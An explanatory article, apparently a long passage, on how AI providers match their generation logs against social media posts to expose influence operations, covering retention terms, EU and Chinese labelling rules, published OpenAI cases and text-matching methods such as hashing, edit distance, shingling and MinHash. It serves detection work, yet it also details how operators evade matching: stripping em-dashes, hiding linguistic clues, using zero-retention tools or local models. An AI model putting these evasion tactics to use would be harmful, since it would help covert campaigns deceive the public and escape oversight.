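# Matching AI providers' generation logs against posts on social platforms

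## What the AI provider sees and what the platform sees

Matching generation logs against posts is a way to find out whether something a person made with an AI service later appeared in public, and under whose name. It combines the records of two kinds of company. An AI provider runs a generative model, as OpenAI runs ChatGPT, and can keep a generation log, which records each request, the account behind it, the time, and the model's output. Each text, image, audio clip or video the model returns is one generation. A platform is a service where people publish, such as Facebook, X, Telegram or Substack, and it holds the posts and the accounts that made them. The provider's record usually ends when the user copies the text out of the chat window, and the platform's record begins when somebody pastes text in.

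Investigators match generation logs against posts mainly to expose influence operations. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines these as covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience. The definition deliberately covers both true and false messages, from any sender. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses a similar definition, based on whether the people behind the effort hide their identity or intentions. So a campaign made entirely of accurate statements can be an influence operation, and fact-checking would not detect it. Influence operations are run by governments against foreigners and by politicians against their own voters.

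The usual tool is the sockpuppet, a fake account run under an invented identity. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that tried to influence the 2016 US election, had accounts posing as Black Americans and others posing as conservative activists. Small slips can give such accounts away, like a misused idiom or a backtick where an English speaker would type an apostrophe. Reusing text can also expose them. Goldstein and colleagues point out that many campaigns were discovered because the same text appeared under many different names. They warned that language models would remove this clue, since an operator can now ask a model for a different comment for each account.

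### One request, seven comments

In an invented example, a district is arguing over the proposed Marlow dam. A user asks a chatbot to write seven short comments, each in the voice of a different local opponent. One reads: "My power bill went up again this winter. If the Marlow dam goes ahead, families like mine will pay for it twice. Who asked us?"

Nobody can tell from the request alone whether it is misuse. A teacher might want the comments for a classroom debate, a novelist for a scene at a town meeting, or the dam company's press officer for practice answering objections. Each could type the same words as someone with seven fake accounts ready. Posting the results isn't necessarily deceptive either. Goldstein and colleagues list customer-service bots, parody accounts and automated news announcements among the plausibly legitimate uses of AI text on social media. The Marlow request becomes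 part of an influence operation when one person publishes the comments as the views of seven residents who do not exist.

A provider has more to go on than a single request. The real case closest to the Marlow dam appears in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). A group of users, probably in China, asked ChatGPT for short English comments claiming that data centers were pushing up household electricity costs. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, posed as Americans from various backgrounds, and connected through VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. Users in a second cluster asked for set numbers of comments, with short character limits and a colloquial tone. One of them called their own accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. A novelist's use of the model is unlikely to show all of these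 signs. This is presumably why OpenAI, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes its approach as looking at patterns of behaviour and not at isolated exchanges with the model.

The provider can't tell from a pattern of requests what users published, and it can't rely on what they type about their own success. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes Russian operators who used the chatbot mostly to write progress reports for their superiors. OpenAI looked into the claims in those reports and found some of them accurate. In other cases, the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

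On Facebook, the Marlow comment appears under a local newspaper's story about the dam. It is 25 words long, with no link, no abuse and no factual claim about the dam that a moderator could easily check. Over the next few days the other six comments appear under other names, and no two share a sentence. Each looks like an ordinary complaint because that is what the user asked for, and many real residents may hold the same view. The operators in the data center case made use of this overlap with real opinion by posting their comments on X alongside links to legitimate news stories about electricity prices.

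Goldstein and colleagues judged that the tools available in early 2023 for detecting machine-written text did not work on texts the length of a typical post, fell short of the confidence a platform would need before acting against an account, and would probably do worse as models improved. But the platform does have information about accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Facebook Page called "El Horizonte" that claimed an editorial address in Argentina, while Facebook's own information showed administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which a self-described American freelance writer had an Instagram account based in Iran.

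Careful operators work to remove these traces. In the data center case, they uploaded a work report to ChatGPT that discussed building everyday personas on Facebook, keeping backup accounts and separating their activity so that the platform would not notice the coordination. The AI provider had this report in its records, but Facebook could not see it.

For the Marlow comments, the split looks like this:

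| Information | AI provider | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the request | Yes | No |
| All seven comments as one batch | Yes | No |
| Where and when a comment appeared | Only by searching public pages | Yes |
| The account that posted it | Only what the public profile shows | Yes, including private account data |
| Who read it or replied | Public counts and replies at most | Yes |

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places the provider in an "intermediate" phase of an operation. When operators start using the model, they usually have email addresses and social media accounts but have not yet published the finished product. Email and internet companies see the earlier stages, and platforms see the later ones.

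### Searching from the log and searching from the post

A search can start from a logged generation. The provider takes the texts that a suspected account received and looks for them on the public web. For the Marlow dam, that means seven searches, one for each comment. OpenAI did this in operation Fish Food, where it found comments from a Russia-linked account posted word for word on X and Telegram. The provider doesn't need anyone's cooperation, and it examines only the generations of an account it has other reasons to distrust. However, it can find only what public search exposes. If the Marlow comments went to a private WhatsApp group, all seven searches would find nothing, and the provider couldn't tell whether the user had posted them privately or not at all.

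A search can also start from a suspicious post. Someone at the platform notices the Marlow comment, perhaps because the account is two days old, and asks the provider whether its model wrote it. Only the provider can answer, and only if it still has the log. This search is much bigger and more intrusive, because the provider must compare the post with every user's generations, including those of all the teachers and novelists.

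It can also reveal far more. A match on one comment leads to the request, which contains the other six. The provider can then search for those six, which may lead to six accounts that the platform had no reason to suspect. Goldstein and colleagues expected that once a provider knows a user is reposting generations, it can work with platforms to find that user's other posted generations and catch accounts that the platforms missed.

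Published cases tend to mix the two directions. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed websites that it attributed to STORM-2035, an Iranian operation. OpenAI used that report to find related activity on ChatGPT, then found that the same people were generating content that appeared on X and Instagram. After OpenAI shared this with other companies, Meta confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, which nobody had publicly connected to STORM-2035 before.

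It is not always clear whether a search started from posts on a platform or from the provider's log. OpenAI wrote that its August 2026 case against the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community promoted from Russia, began as an investigation into AI-generated social media posts. The company then identified generated comments on five platforms, some from accounts that appeared to belong to everyday users. It did not explain whether it first found those comments on the platforms or in its own log.

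### The steps of a match

Whichever end it starts from, a search has to get through roughly the same work, in this order:

1. Collect. The investigator gathers generations on one side and posts on the other, with times and accounts attached. Anything missing here cannot match later.
2. Normalise. Software puts both sets of text into the same form. If the user posts the Marlow comment with an added line break and the hashtag #NoMarlowDam, a strict character-by-character comparison fails. Setting hashtags aside and evening out spaces, capitals and punctuation fixes that.
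3. Find candidates. A fast, rough search throws out nearly everything. Suppose a log holds a billion generations and a platform supplies a million posts. That makes a million billion pairs, and at a million comparisons a second the full job would take about 32 years. An index, which works like the one at the back of a book, can go straight to the few generations that mention Marlow, bills and families.
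4. Score. A slower comparison gives each remaining pair a number for how similar the two texts are. Pairs above a chosen threshold count as possible matches. An identical copy scores highest. If someone has changed "will pay for it twice" to "get charged double", the score depends on whether the method compares words or meanings.
5. Review. A person checks what the number cannot show. Did the post come before the generation? Then the post cannot be a copy of it, and the user may have pasted a stranger's comment into the chat to translate it or argue with it. The reviewer also looks at whether the accounts have anything else in common.
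6. Act. The provider can ban the user, send its findings to the platform, keep watching, or drop the matter. What happens to the accounts on Facebook is Facebook's decision.

This account is inferred from what the task requires, not drawn from internal documents. In the Fish Food case, OpenAI wrote that it identified exact matches with "open-source investigative techniques", but gave no thresholds and no count of the posts it searched. It has disclosed a little more about review, saying in its October 2024 report that new AI tools had cut some analytical steps from days to minutes and that investigations still needed intensive human judgment throughout.

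### Where the idea came from

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from November 2022, Scott Aaronson discussed searching a provider's stored outputs. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was spending a year at OpenAI, asked why the company, which controls the server, shouldn't just store everything in a "giant database" and consult it later. He raised the idea mostly to argue for his own project, a watermark that would hide a statistical signal in the model's choice of words for OpenAI to detect later.

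Aaronson granted that this could be done, and that high-stakes cases involving law enforcement might even require it. His main worry was privacy, because it is hard to tell someone whether GPT wrote a text without potentially revealing how other people have used GPT. If anyone could query the log, a suspicious manager could paste in a guess at an employee's resignation letter and see whether it matched. Aaronson also saw a problem with very probable text. Every user who asks for the first hundred prime numbers gets the same list, so finding that list in the log is almost no evidence of where a particular copy came from. A match on the whole Marlow comment would be much better evidence than a match on only its last three words, "Who asked us?"

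His preferred method, watermarking, also has a problem with short comments like these. By his account, the watermark needed a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to give a reasonable signal, and the Marlow comment has about thirty. For short political comments, the database he set aside looks like the more useful tool.

Aaronson was thinking about someone who has a text and wants to know whether GPT wrote it. Goldstein and colleagues considered the role of platforms in their January 2023 report, which grew out of a 2021 workshop and a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They proposed that model owners might store outputs to trace them back to users. Social media companies would flag posts they suspected of being inauthentic, and the two sides would work out together whether a model had written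 any of them.

The proposal listed several weaknesses. Matching would not cover encrypted channels, and platforms such as Parler and Gab seemed unlikely to help. Every provider would need agreements with many platforms. If the search relied on hashes, short codes that change completely when the text changes at all, an operator could avoid detection by altering one word. Looser matching would catch the altered copy but leave more doubt about the origin of any single post. According to the proposal, a large enough campaign could still be tied to a model with meaningful confidence. The proposal presented the idea as an option to consider, without endorsing or testing it. Later in 2023, other researchers tested searching stored outputs for reworded text.

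The two sources differ on the risks. Goldstein and colleagues saw few obvious downsides as long as detection was accurate, and the risk they named was flagging the wrong accounts. Aaronson's privacy objection applies even when every answer is correct. It is strongest against a log that anyone may query with any text, and much weaker against a provider that looks for the published comments of one user it already suspects. When a platform asks about a single post, the strength of the objection is somewhere in between, depending on how much the provider reveals in its reply.

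## What generation logs contain, how long they last and what they miss

All of these searches can find a comment's text only if the provider still has it. Often the provider has already deleted it, and sometimes the provider never had it because another company's model or a person wrote the comment.

### The fields a match needs

A provider can match the Marlow comment using only the verbatim text of the generation, but an investigator needs the other fields to interpret the match. The request shows that somebody ordered the comments as a batch, and the account links that batch to the same customer's requests on other days.

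Real logs hold these fields and some others. OpenAI's API lets other companies' software send requests to its models. The data terms for that API list prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of misuse. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* mentions login details, device identifiers, IP addresses and safety filter triggers. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, unless they connect through a VPN.

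The time of a generation can rule out a match. In an operation that OpenAI named Trolling Stone, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, a Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT on 26 October 2025, and the article appeared online the next day. If it had appeared online first, the user might have been a reader who pasted it in from the web.

The language of a request is useful evidence because the operator tries to remove traces of it from the published text. The people promoting the International Burke Institute wrote their requests in Russian, mostly for comments in English, and OpenAI found that they had told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue to where they came from. If ChatGPT did this well, a reader on Substack would see ordinary English, but the provider would still have the Russian request.

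The account field is less helpful when people reach a model through another company's product. If a marketing company builds a comment-writing tool on an API, the provider's customer is the marketing company, and the provider may know nothing about that company's own customer who typed the Marlow request.

On the platform's side, the investigator wants the post, the account, the time, any edits and the location of whoever runs the account. Outsiders can see some of this:

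| Platform field | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|
| Post | The text of public posts, for as long as they stay up |
| Account | Name, profile and follower count, and sometimes the creation date, but not the email address, phone number or login records |
| Time | The displayed time of posting |
| Edits | Often a label showing that the post has changed, and on some platforms the earlier versions |
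| Administrator location | The country, for some Facebook Pages |

Facebook's page transparency settings are unusually useful here because they list a Page's old names and sometimes show its administrators' locations. In Trolling Stone, four of the six Pages posing as Argentine news outlets displayed those locations. In another case, a Page called "Kenya Watchtower" had originally been called "Farmtown5", which suggested to OpenAI that the operators had acquired it from an unrelated supplier. X displays how many views a post has had. For Bluesky, a free online tool gives the date an account joined, and OpenAI used it to find that five accounts impersonating the same man had all joined on 5 December 2024.

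Hui Bo was a target of the Chinese campaign described below. A ChatGPT user claimed that operators had filed thousands of abuse reports against Hui's replies on X to get his account restricted. OpenAI could see that X had restricted the account, but it couldn't confirm that anyone had sent the reports, because only X would have them.

### How long providers keep the text

The retention terms below are the companies' own, mostly as they stood in 2026. They differ more between products than between companies.

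An ordinary ChatGPT conversation stays on the user's account until the user or a workplace policy deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules the conversation for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the user's identity or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Temporary chats, which never appear in the user's history, may stay on OpenAI's systems for up to 30 days. Litigation can disrupt this schedule. When the New York Times demanded user data in court, OpenAI repeated to its users both the 30-day rule and the exception for legal requirements.

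Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also removes a consumer chat from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If users let the company train on their chats, it also keeps a copy, stripped of identifying details, for up to five years. In principle, such a copy could show that Claude wrote the Marlow comment, but it wouldn't identify the person who requested the comment, and Anthropic keeps these copies for training models.

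Google deletes activity in its Gemini app after 18 months by default, according to Google's *Gemini*, and users can shorten or lengthen that period. If they turn activity saving off, Google keeps new conversations for up to 72 hours. It keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, but disconnects them from the user's Google account (Google, 2025). Later guides from Terms.Law and DeleteMe repeat the three-year and 72-hour periods. In its May 2026 notice, Google (2026) added that even when activity saving is off, it still uses chats to protect itself and the public, sometimes with help from human reviewers.

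On consumer products, the user mostly decides how long the evidence lasts. An operator who never clears the chat history leaves a record going back to the first day. Deleting a chat erases the record of it in a month, unless a classifier has flagged the chat.

Default retention periods are shorter for business customers who use an API. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days for API inputs and outputs, but its newer *API and data retention* describes a default of not retaining conversation content, except for certain powerful models. The safest assumption for matching is that logs will be available for at most 30 days.

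Google keeps prompts, context and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. In *Preview*, the developer Simon Willison quoted a Google email saying that the company would start logging paying customers' API use in December 2024, solely to detect abuse and make legally required disclosures. Large companies' prompts may not be logged, because in 2025 Google exempted customers with invoiced billing from prompt logging on Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses, and let other customers apply for an exemption.

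### Zero-retention contracts

Some businesses have contracts that require the model provider to store nothing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps neither prompts nor responses under these contracts once it has processed a request. Automated checks still run during processing, but nobody can later compare the output with a post.

Even under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, an exception that matters a great deal for matching. OpenAI has an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. It can also withdraw zero retention for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it must first notify the customer in writing, and an influence operation that received such a notice would presumably switch providers.

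In June 2026 Anthropic tried to narrow this gap for its most capable models by requiring 30 days of retention, even from customers who previously had none. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so the company has to store them and look at them together. Its main concerns were espionage, extortion and attempts to break its safeguards, but the same is true of a campaign that orders a few political comments a day. When customers use these models through Google's cloud, Google keeps the text for up to 30 days, and customers must agree to share it with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

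Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that by September the company was letting eligible customers use Claude Fable 5.1 with zero retention while it prepared a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. OpenAI had announced a similar system in August. It looks for patterns across a customer's stored requests and sends OpenAI the category and severity of an alert, but none of the text.

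This could work well for spotting a suspicious customer but is much worse for matching, since the provider would know that something was wrong but have no text to search for. The customer would have the text, so a marketing firm running sockpuppets would control the evidence against itself. Zero retention requires the provider's approval, so a small troll farm is unlikely to get it directly, but it might well be using a writing tool whose developer has it.

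### When the post turns up after the log entry has gone

Suppose the user generates the seven Marlow comments on 1 March and posts them that week. Someone at the platform notices one and sends it to the provider on 10 April. Whether the provider can find it depends on which product the user chose, assuming that no classifier flagged the request and no legal hold applies:

| How the user made the comments on 1 March | Last day the text should exist | Findable on 10 April? |
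|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Claude, saved chat | No fixed date | Yes |
| ChatGPT or Claude, chat deleted the same day | 31 March | No |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | 31 March | No |
| OpenAI API, default terms | 31 March | No |
| Gemini app, default settings | 1 September of the next year | Yes |
| Gemini app, activity saving off | 4 March | No |
| Gemini API, 55-day log | 25 April | Yes |
| API with zero retention | 1 March | No |

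If the text is gone, the search on 10 April returns nothing, just as it would if a real resident had typed the comment. The provider may still have other records of the account. For example, three years after a flagged chat, Anthropic could still have its classifier's score, but under its standard terms it would have deleted the chat. An investigator would know that something in the account once looked bad but couldn't check it against the post.

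The investigation may be able to continue if the same person is still running the campaign, because the platform can send newer posts. A match on one of those leads to the account and to any older chats the user never deleted. Platforms therefore have good reason to send their most recent examples along with the most striking ones.

Log deletion does far less harm to a search that starts from the log than to one that starts from a post. A provider that becomes suspicious of the Marlow user on 5 March can keep the seven comments under the security and abuse exceptions and look for them on Facebook in April or August. A provider that starts from the post can find a match only if the log still contains the text. Early suspicion about an account is therefore very useful, even when there isn't yet enough evidence for a ban.

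Posts disappear too. In the Chinese case below, the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days. OpenAI concluded that the public evidence it found was probably incomplete. Only the platforms could have supplied the missing posts, and only if they had kept copies.

### What EU and Chinese rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Providers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to show how they comply. The final version of the Code came out on 10 June 2026, and it is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

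The Code's first draft, from December 2025, called for logging or fingerprinting (storing a compact code computed from the content to recognise copies) "where necessary". According to JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*, that depended on the nature of the service and the weaknesses of the other marking methods. The final text made both techniques optional, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) noted. Signatories "may" use them as a supplement, and the Code defines "may" as something the law does not require. Signatories can't rely on a log alone to comply.

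The Code requires a watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens but exempts very short text, which would include the Marlow comment. A provider can therefore comply fully with the Code and have no way to recognise a short political comment like that one a week later.

A provider that chooses to log under the Code must limit the log to outputs. It must also let users control what is stored and for how long, and delete entries once they have served their purpose. The European Commission added that the measure should not be read as a general commitment to keep prompts. A provider could use such a log to confirm that its model wrote the Marlow comment, but the log wouldn't contain the request showing that six others were generated with it. An operator could also use the controls to shorten the storage period. These limits appear to cover only logs that a provider keeps for recognising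 AI content. The Code doesn't ask for or forbid the abuse logs described earlier, which have a different purpose.

The underlying marking duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, but Freshfields points out that systems already on the market by then have until 2 December.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, include a narrow logging rule. Providers normally have to put a visible label on certain kinds of content. Article 9 lets a user ask for a version without the label if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling it. The provider must then keep the relevant logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months. That is much longer than the 30 or 55 days in the American API terms, and it covers people who asked for unlabelled content, a group investigators would care about. But the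 rule does not require providers to store every generation, and Article 9 does not explicitly require the log to include the text itself.

### Text that never entered the log

Even a provider that kept all its logs forever would have only its own models' output. OpenAI's February 2026 case on what a ChatGPT user called "cyber special operations" is the clearest published example of how much activity one provider's logs can miss.

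In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was plainly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report included a hashtag that translates roughly as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtag and found it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art site, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so another developer's model probably made those four.

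A search comparing generations with posts would have found nothing in this case, because ChatGPT had only edited internal paperwork. The investigators connected the logs to the posts through a hashtag in the user's request. A hashtag is weaker evidence than a copied comment, since anyone can type one. But this hashtag was rare, and many of the accounts that posted it were created in late October, around the time the user brought the report to ChatGPT.

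In other reports, the user described teams running AI models on their own machines, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, the models' developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have no log of what the teams wrote and could not help a platform check a post. The teams might have their own records but are unlikely to share them. The user reported that one province had 300 operators and that one unit had counted more than 50,000 posts across over 200 Western platforms. OpenAI learned about the effort because the user asked for help with their writing.

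The operation behind the Burke Institute used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute's website, but OpenAI found that its models had not written the articles on the site. Investigators checked 36 articles that the site linked to its supposed experts, and 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One was a migration study credited to an Australian professor of food science. Other articles looked like machine translations from a Slavic language, including one that called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. The site's reports ranking countries by "sovereignty", which tended to favor Russia, did not come from OpenAI's models either.

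OpenAI's log therefore contained the promotional posts but not the material they promoted. Anyone judging the operation by its matched posts would have seen only short promotional messages with few views. But the posts linked to the website, and from there the investigators could examine the rest by ordinary means. One operator had also used ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of what those channels were doing. These requests pointed to the channels whether or not ChatGPT had written anything on them.

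Operators can also split the work on a single item between companies. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes Russian operators who had ChatGPT write a video script, cut it into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each piece. They took the prompts to another company's video model, which OpenAI could not identify. The other company presumably had the video, so a search of OpenAI's log for it would fail, but a search for a transcript of the narration might succeed. One caption contained a French spelling mistake that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation, probably because somebody had transcribed it from the audio.

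In the "Kenya Watchtower" case, the user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Gemini. On another occasion, the user uploaded a picture that seemed to come from Gemini and asked ChatGPT to change it. The edited picture became the banner of a Facebook Page. Google may have had a record of the original and OpenAI had the edited version, but neither company's log would have shown the whole process.

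Generation logs also don't include what people write themselves. In the Fish Food operation, the X and Telegram accounts that posted ChatGPT's comments sometimes posted material that OpenAI's models had not produced, so a few matches on an account don't mean that a model wrote everything on it. If the Marlow user types an eighth comment by hand and posts it from an eighth account, it won't be in the provider's log. Facebook might still connect it to the other seven if the user logs in to all eight accounts from the same phone.

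## Matching copied and lightly edited text

Even if the log still holds a comment, the posted version may differ from it by a hashtag, a missing dash or a changed word. *Finding Similar Items* (2011), a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, explains several well-known methods for finding copies despite such changes. OpenAI does not say that it uses any of these methods, but it describes some of the edits they would have to handle, and those edits are small.

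### The missing em-dashes

The best public evidence of light editing concerns the em-dash, which many readers now take as a sign of AI writing. In Trolling Stone, OpenAI found at least one published article that was almost identical to ChatGPT's version except that it lacked the em-dashes. OpenAI interpreted this as an attempt to hide where the text came from. The same thing happened in No Bell, an operation probably run from Russia that placed articles about African politics on news sites across the continent. OpenAI began investigating it after a lead from Meta. In one long article on a Ghanaian website, the missing dashes left garbled sentences. The opening, for example, had lost the dash that followed "ceasefire" in ChatGPT's version.

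The No Bell user also sometimes asked ChatGPT to leave out the dashes. OpenAI had already reported similar requests from scam operations that probably originated in Cambodia. If the model writes without dashes, the logged text has none either, so a post copied straight from the chat matches the log exactly. The two differ only if someone edits the text after it leaves the chat window.

Some operators do neither. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a Chinese network named partly for the em-dashes in its posts on X.

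Removing dashes from generated text does little to prevent a match in the log, because software can remove them from both the post and the logged text before comparing the two. It may still fool a reader who looks for dashes.

### Normalisation

Normalisation does this for every difference that says little about who wrote the words. A reasonable set of rules for political comments would be:

- Change all letters to lower case.
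- Replace punctuation, including every kind of dash, with a space, then reduce each run of spaces to one.
- Set links, hashtags, usernames and emoji aside in a separate field.
- Convert look-alike characters to a standard form, so that a Cyrillic "а" inside an English word becomes a Latin "a".

If someone posts the Marlow comment with "AGAIN" in capitals, an angry face after "winter" and a link to the newspaper, these steps turn it back into the same 25-word string as the generation.

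Links and hashtags need this treatment in real cases. The data center comments appeared on X with hashtags such as #capacityauction and #datacenters. According to OpenAI, the operators also used ChatGPT to put links in front of text and to strip hyperlinks out, so a link might appear in the log but not in the post, or the reverse. Quoted posts cause a similar problem. OpenAI shows four Telegram posts from Fish Food that all matched generated comments, and two of these posts quoted one of the others. Unless the software separates a quotation from the new text, it will treat two generated comments as one post.

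ChatGPT usually writes an em dash without spaces, so an operator who deletes one may turn "ceasefire—and" into "ceasefireand". If the matching software replaces the dash in the log with a space, the log will have two words where the post has one. For a strict comparison, it is safer to remove the spaces as well and compare unbroken strings of letters and digits.

Normalisation also discards information. In lower case, "Who asked us?" and "Who asked US?" are the same, though the second might be a complaint about America. Links can also be evidence. Three of the Fish Food comments on Telegram linked to the same article by REST Media, an outlet that researchers have connected to Rybar, the Russian network behind the operation. A gap in a post where the generated text had a dash suggests that somebody copied the text and removed the dash. The software should still search the normalised text,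 but the reviewer should read the originals.

### Exact matches by hashing

Once both texts are in the same form, the test that needs the least computation is a cryptographic hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different code. The provider computes a code for each generation and stores it in an index. To check a post, it computes the post's code and looks it up, which takes about as long in a log of a billion generations as in one of a thousand. Two different texts could in theory share a code, but this is so unlikely that an investigator can ignore it.

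A one-word edit can defeat hash matching, as Goldstein and colleagues pointed out. Changing "families" to "households" is enough to hide the Marlow comment. A slip can have the same effect. The French caption in the Stop News video misspelt ChatGPT's "ses" as "ces", and that one letter would stop a hash of the whole caption from matching.

Hashing each sentence separately is an easy improvement. After the change to "households", the first and last sentences of the Marlow comment still match. The first match is fairly good evidence. The last is weaker because the sentence is "Who asked us?", which people write about many topics.

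### Counting the edits

Edit distance measures how much someone changed a text. Hackage's *Data Text Metrics*, the documentation for a programming library, defines the most common version, Levenshtein distance, as the smallest number of single-character deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Changing "ses" to "ces" takes 1 edit, while changing "families" to "households" takes 9 because the words share little beyond the final "s".

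To compare texts of different lengths, software can divide the distance by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1, so identical texts score 1. The normalised Marlow comment has 122 characters, and the version with "households" has 124. Their similarity is 1 − 9/124, or about 0.93.

This measure handles typing errors and small substitutions well but does badly when text is moved. If the user moves "Who asked us?" from the end of the comment to the beginning, every word is still there, but the software has to delete 13 characters at one end and insert 13 at the other. The similarity falls to 0.79, much lower than for a comment with a new word in it.

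Edit distance is also slow. The usual method fills in a grid that pairs every character in one text with every character in the other, which takes about 15,000 cells for these two comments. The number of pairs of texts also grows much faster than the number of texts. In slides for a Stanford course, Leskovec (2024) calculates that at a million comparisons a second, comparing all pairs among a million documents would take about five days, and comparing all pairs among ten million would take more than a year. Edit distance is therefore best for scoring a short list that another method has produced.

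### Overlapping word sequences

Software can also compare two comments by the short runs of words they share. It records each group of three consecutive words in the normalised comment, from "my power bill", "power bill went" and "bill went up" through to "who asked us". The 25-word Marlow comment gives 23 of these sequences. *Finding Similar Items* calls the technique shingling and uses it to reduce comparing documents to comparing sets.

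The usual score for two sets is their Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. In Leskovec's example, two sets share three of eight distinct items, so their similarity is 3/8. The score ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

Replacing "families" with "households" removes the three sequences that contained "families" and adds three new ones. The two versions share 20 of their 26 distinct sequences, so the similarity is 20/26, or 0.77.

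Suppose the user changes three words: "My power bill *shot* up again this *year*. If the Marlow dam goes ahead, *households* like mine will pay for it twice. Who asked us?" Each new word breaks three sequences, and the new words are far enough apart that no sequence is broken twice. This leaves 14 of the original 23 sequences and adds nine new ones, so the two versions share 14 of 32 sequences, a score of 0.44. The score has fallen by more than half, although most people would see at once that one comment was a copy of the other.

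The score depends on where the edits fall as well as how many there are. Replacing three words in a row breaks only five sequences and leaves a score of 0.64. Moving "Who asked us?" to the front breaks two and leaves 0.84, so the move lowers this score less than the single new word does, although it adds more to the edit distance. Neither score measures meaning. Inserting "not" after "will" reverses the comment's claim but still leaves a Jaccard similarity of 0.81.

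Removing an em dash can lower the match score considerably if the text isn't normalised. Suppose ChatGPT had joined the last two sentences of the Marlow comment as "twice—who asked us", and the user had replaced the dash with a space. Software that splits text only at spaces would treat "twice—who" as one word. The two versions would then share 19 of 26 sequences, for a score of 0.73, which is lower than for a changed word. After normalisation the score is 1. The effect is small in a long article, and by the same calculation an 800-word article that lost ten dashes would still score about 0.92. The No Bell article would probably have been easy to match by this method even with the dashes left in the log's version.

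Three-word sequences are a compromise. With two-word sequences, the comment with three changes would score 0.60 instead of 0.44, but pairs like "will pay" and "like mine" appear in many unrelated posts. Longer sequences are rarer, so a match is better evidence, but each edit breaks more of them. OpenAI found that the Nine-emdash Line network had requested large sets of Cantonese comments for X and Instagram. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so software could compare those comments using sequences of characters instead.

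### Finding candidates with MinHash

Jaccard similarity still needs a pair of texts to work on. MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing find likely pairs without going through all the others.

MinHash uses a formula to compute an effectively random number from each three-word sequence. For each text, the software keeps only the smallest number. The original Marlow comment and the "households" version contain 26 distinct sequences between them, and each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two texts have the same minimum only if that sequence is one of the 20 they share, so the chance of a match is 20 in 26, which is their Jaccard similarity.

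Schönhuth (2023) gives this as a general rule in *Finding Similar Items II*. He then repeats the process with different random numberings, giving each text a list of minimums called a signature. The proportion of places where two signatures agree estimates the similarity of the texts. With 100 numberings, the signatures of the two Marlow comments should agree in about 77 places.

*Finding Similar Items* presents MinHash as a way to compress large sets. For a short comment, however, a signature of 100 four-byte numbers takes up 400 bytes, about three times as much as the comment itself. MinHash is useful for short posts because of what the software can do with the signature next.

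Locality-sensitive hashing splits the signature into bands, for example 20 bands of five numbers. The software files each generation 20 times, once under the five numbers in each band. When a post comes in, the software computes its signature, looks up each of its 20 bands, and retrieves as candidates the generations that match all five numbers in at least one band. It scores only those candidates.

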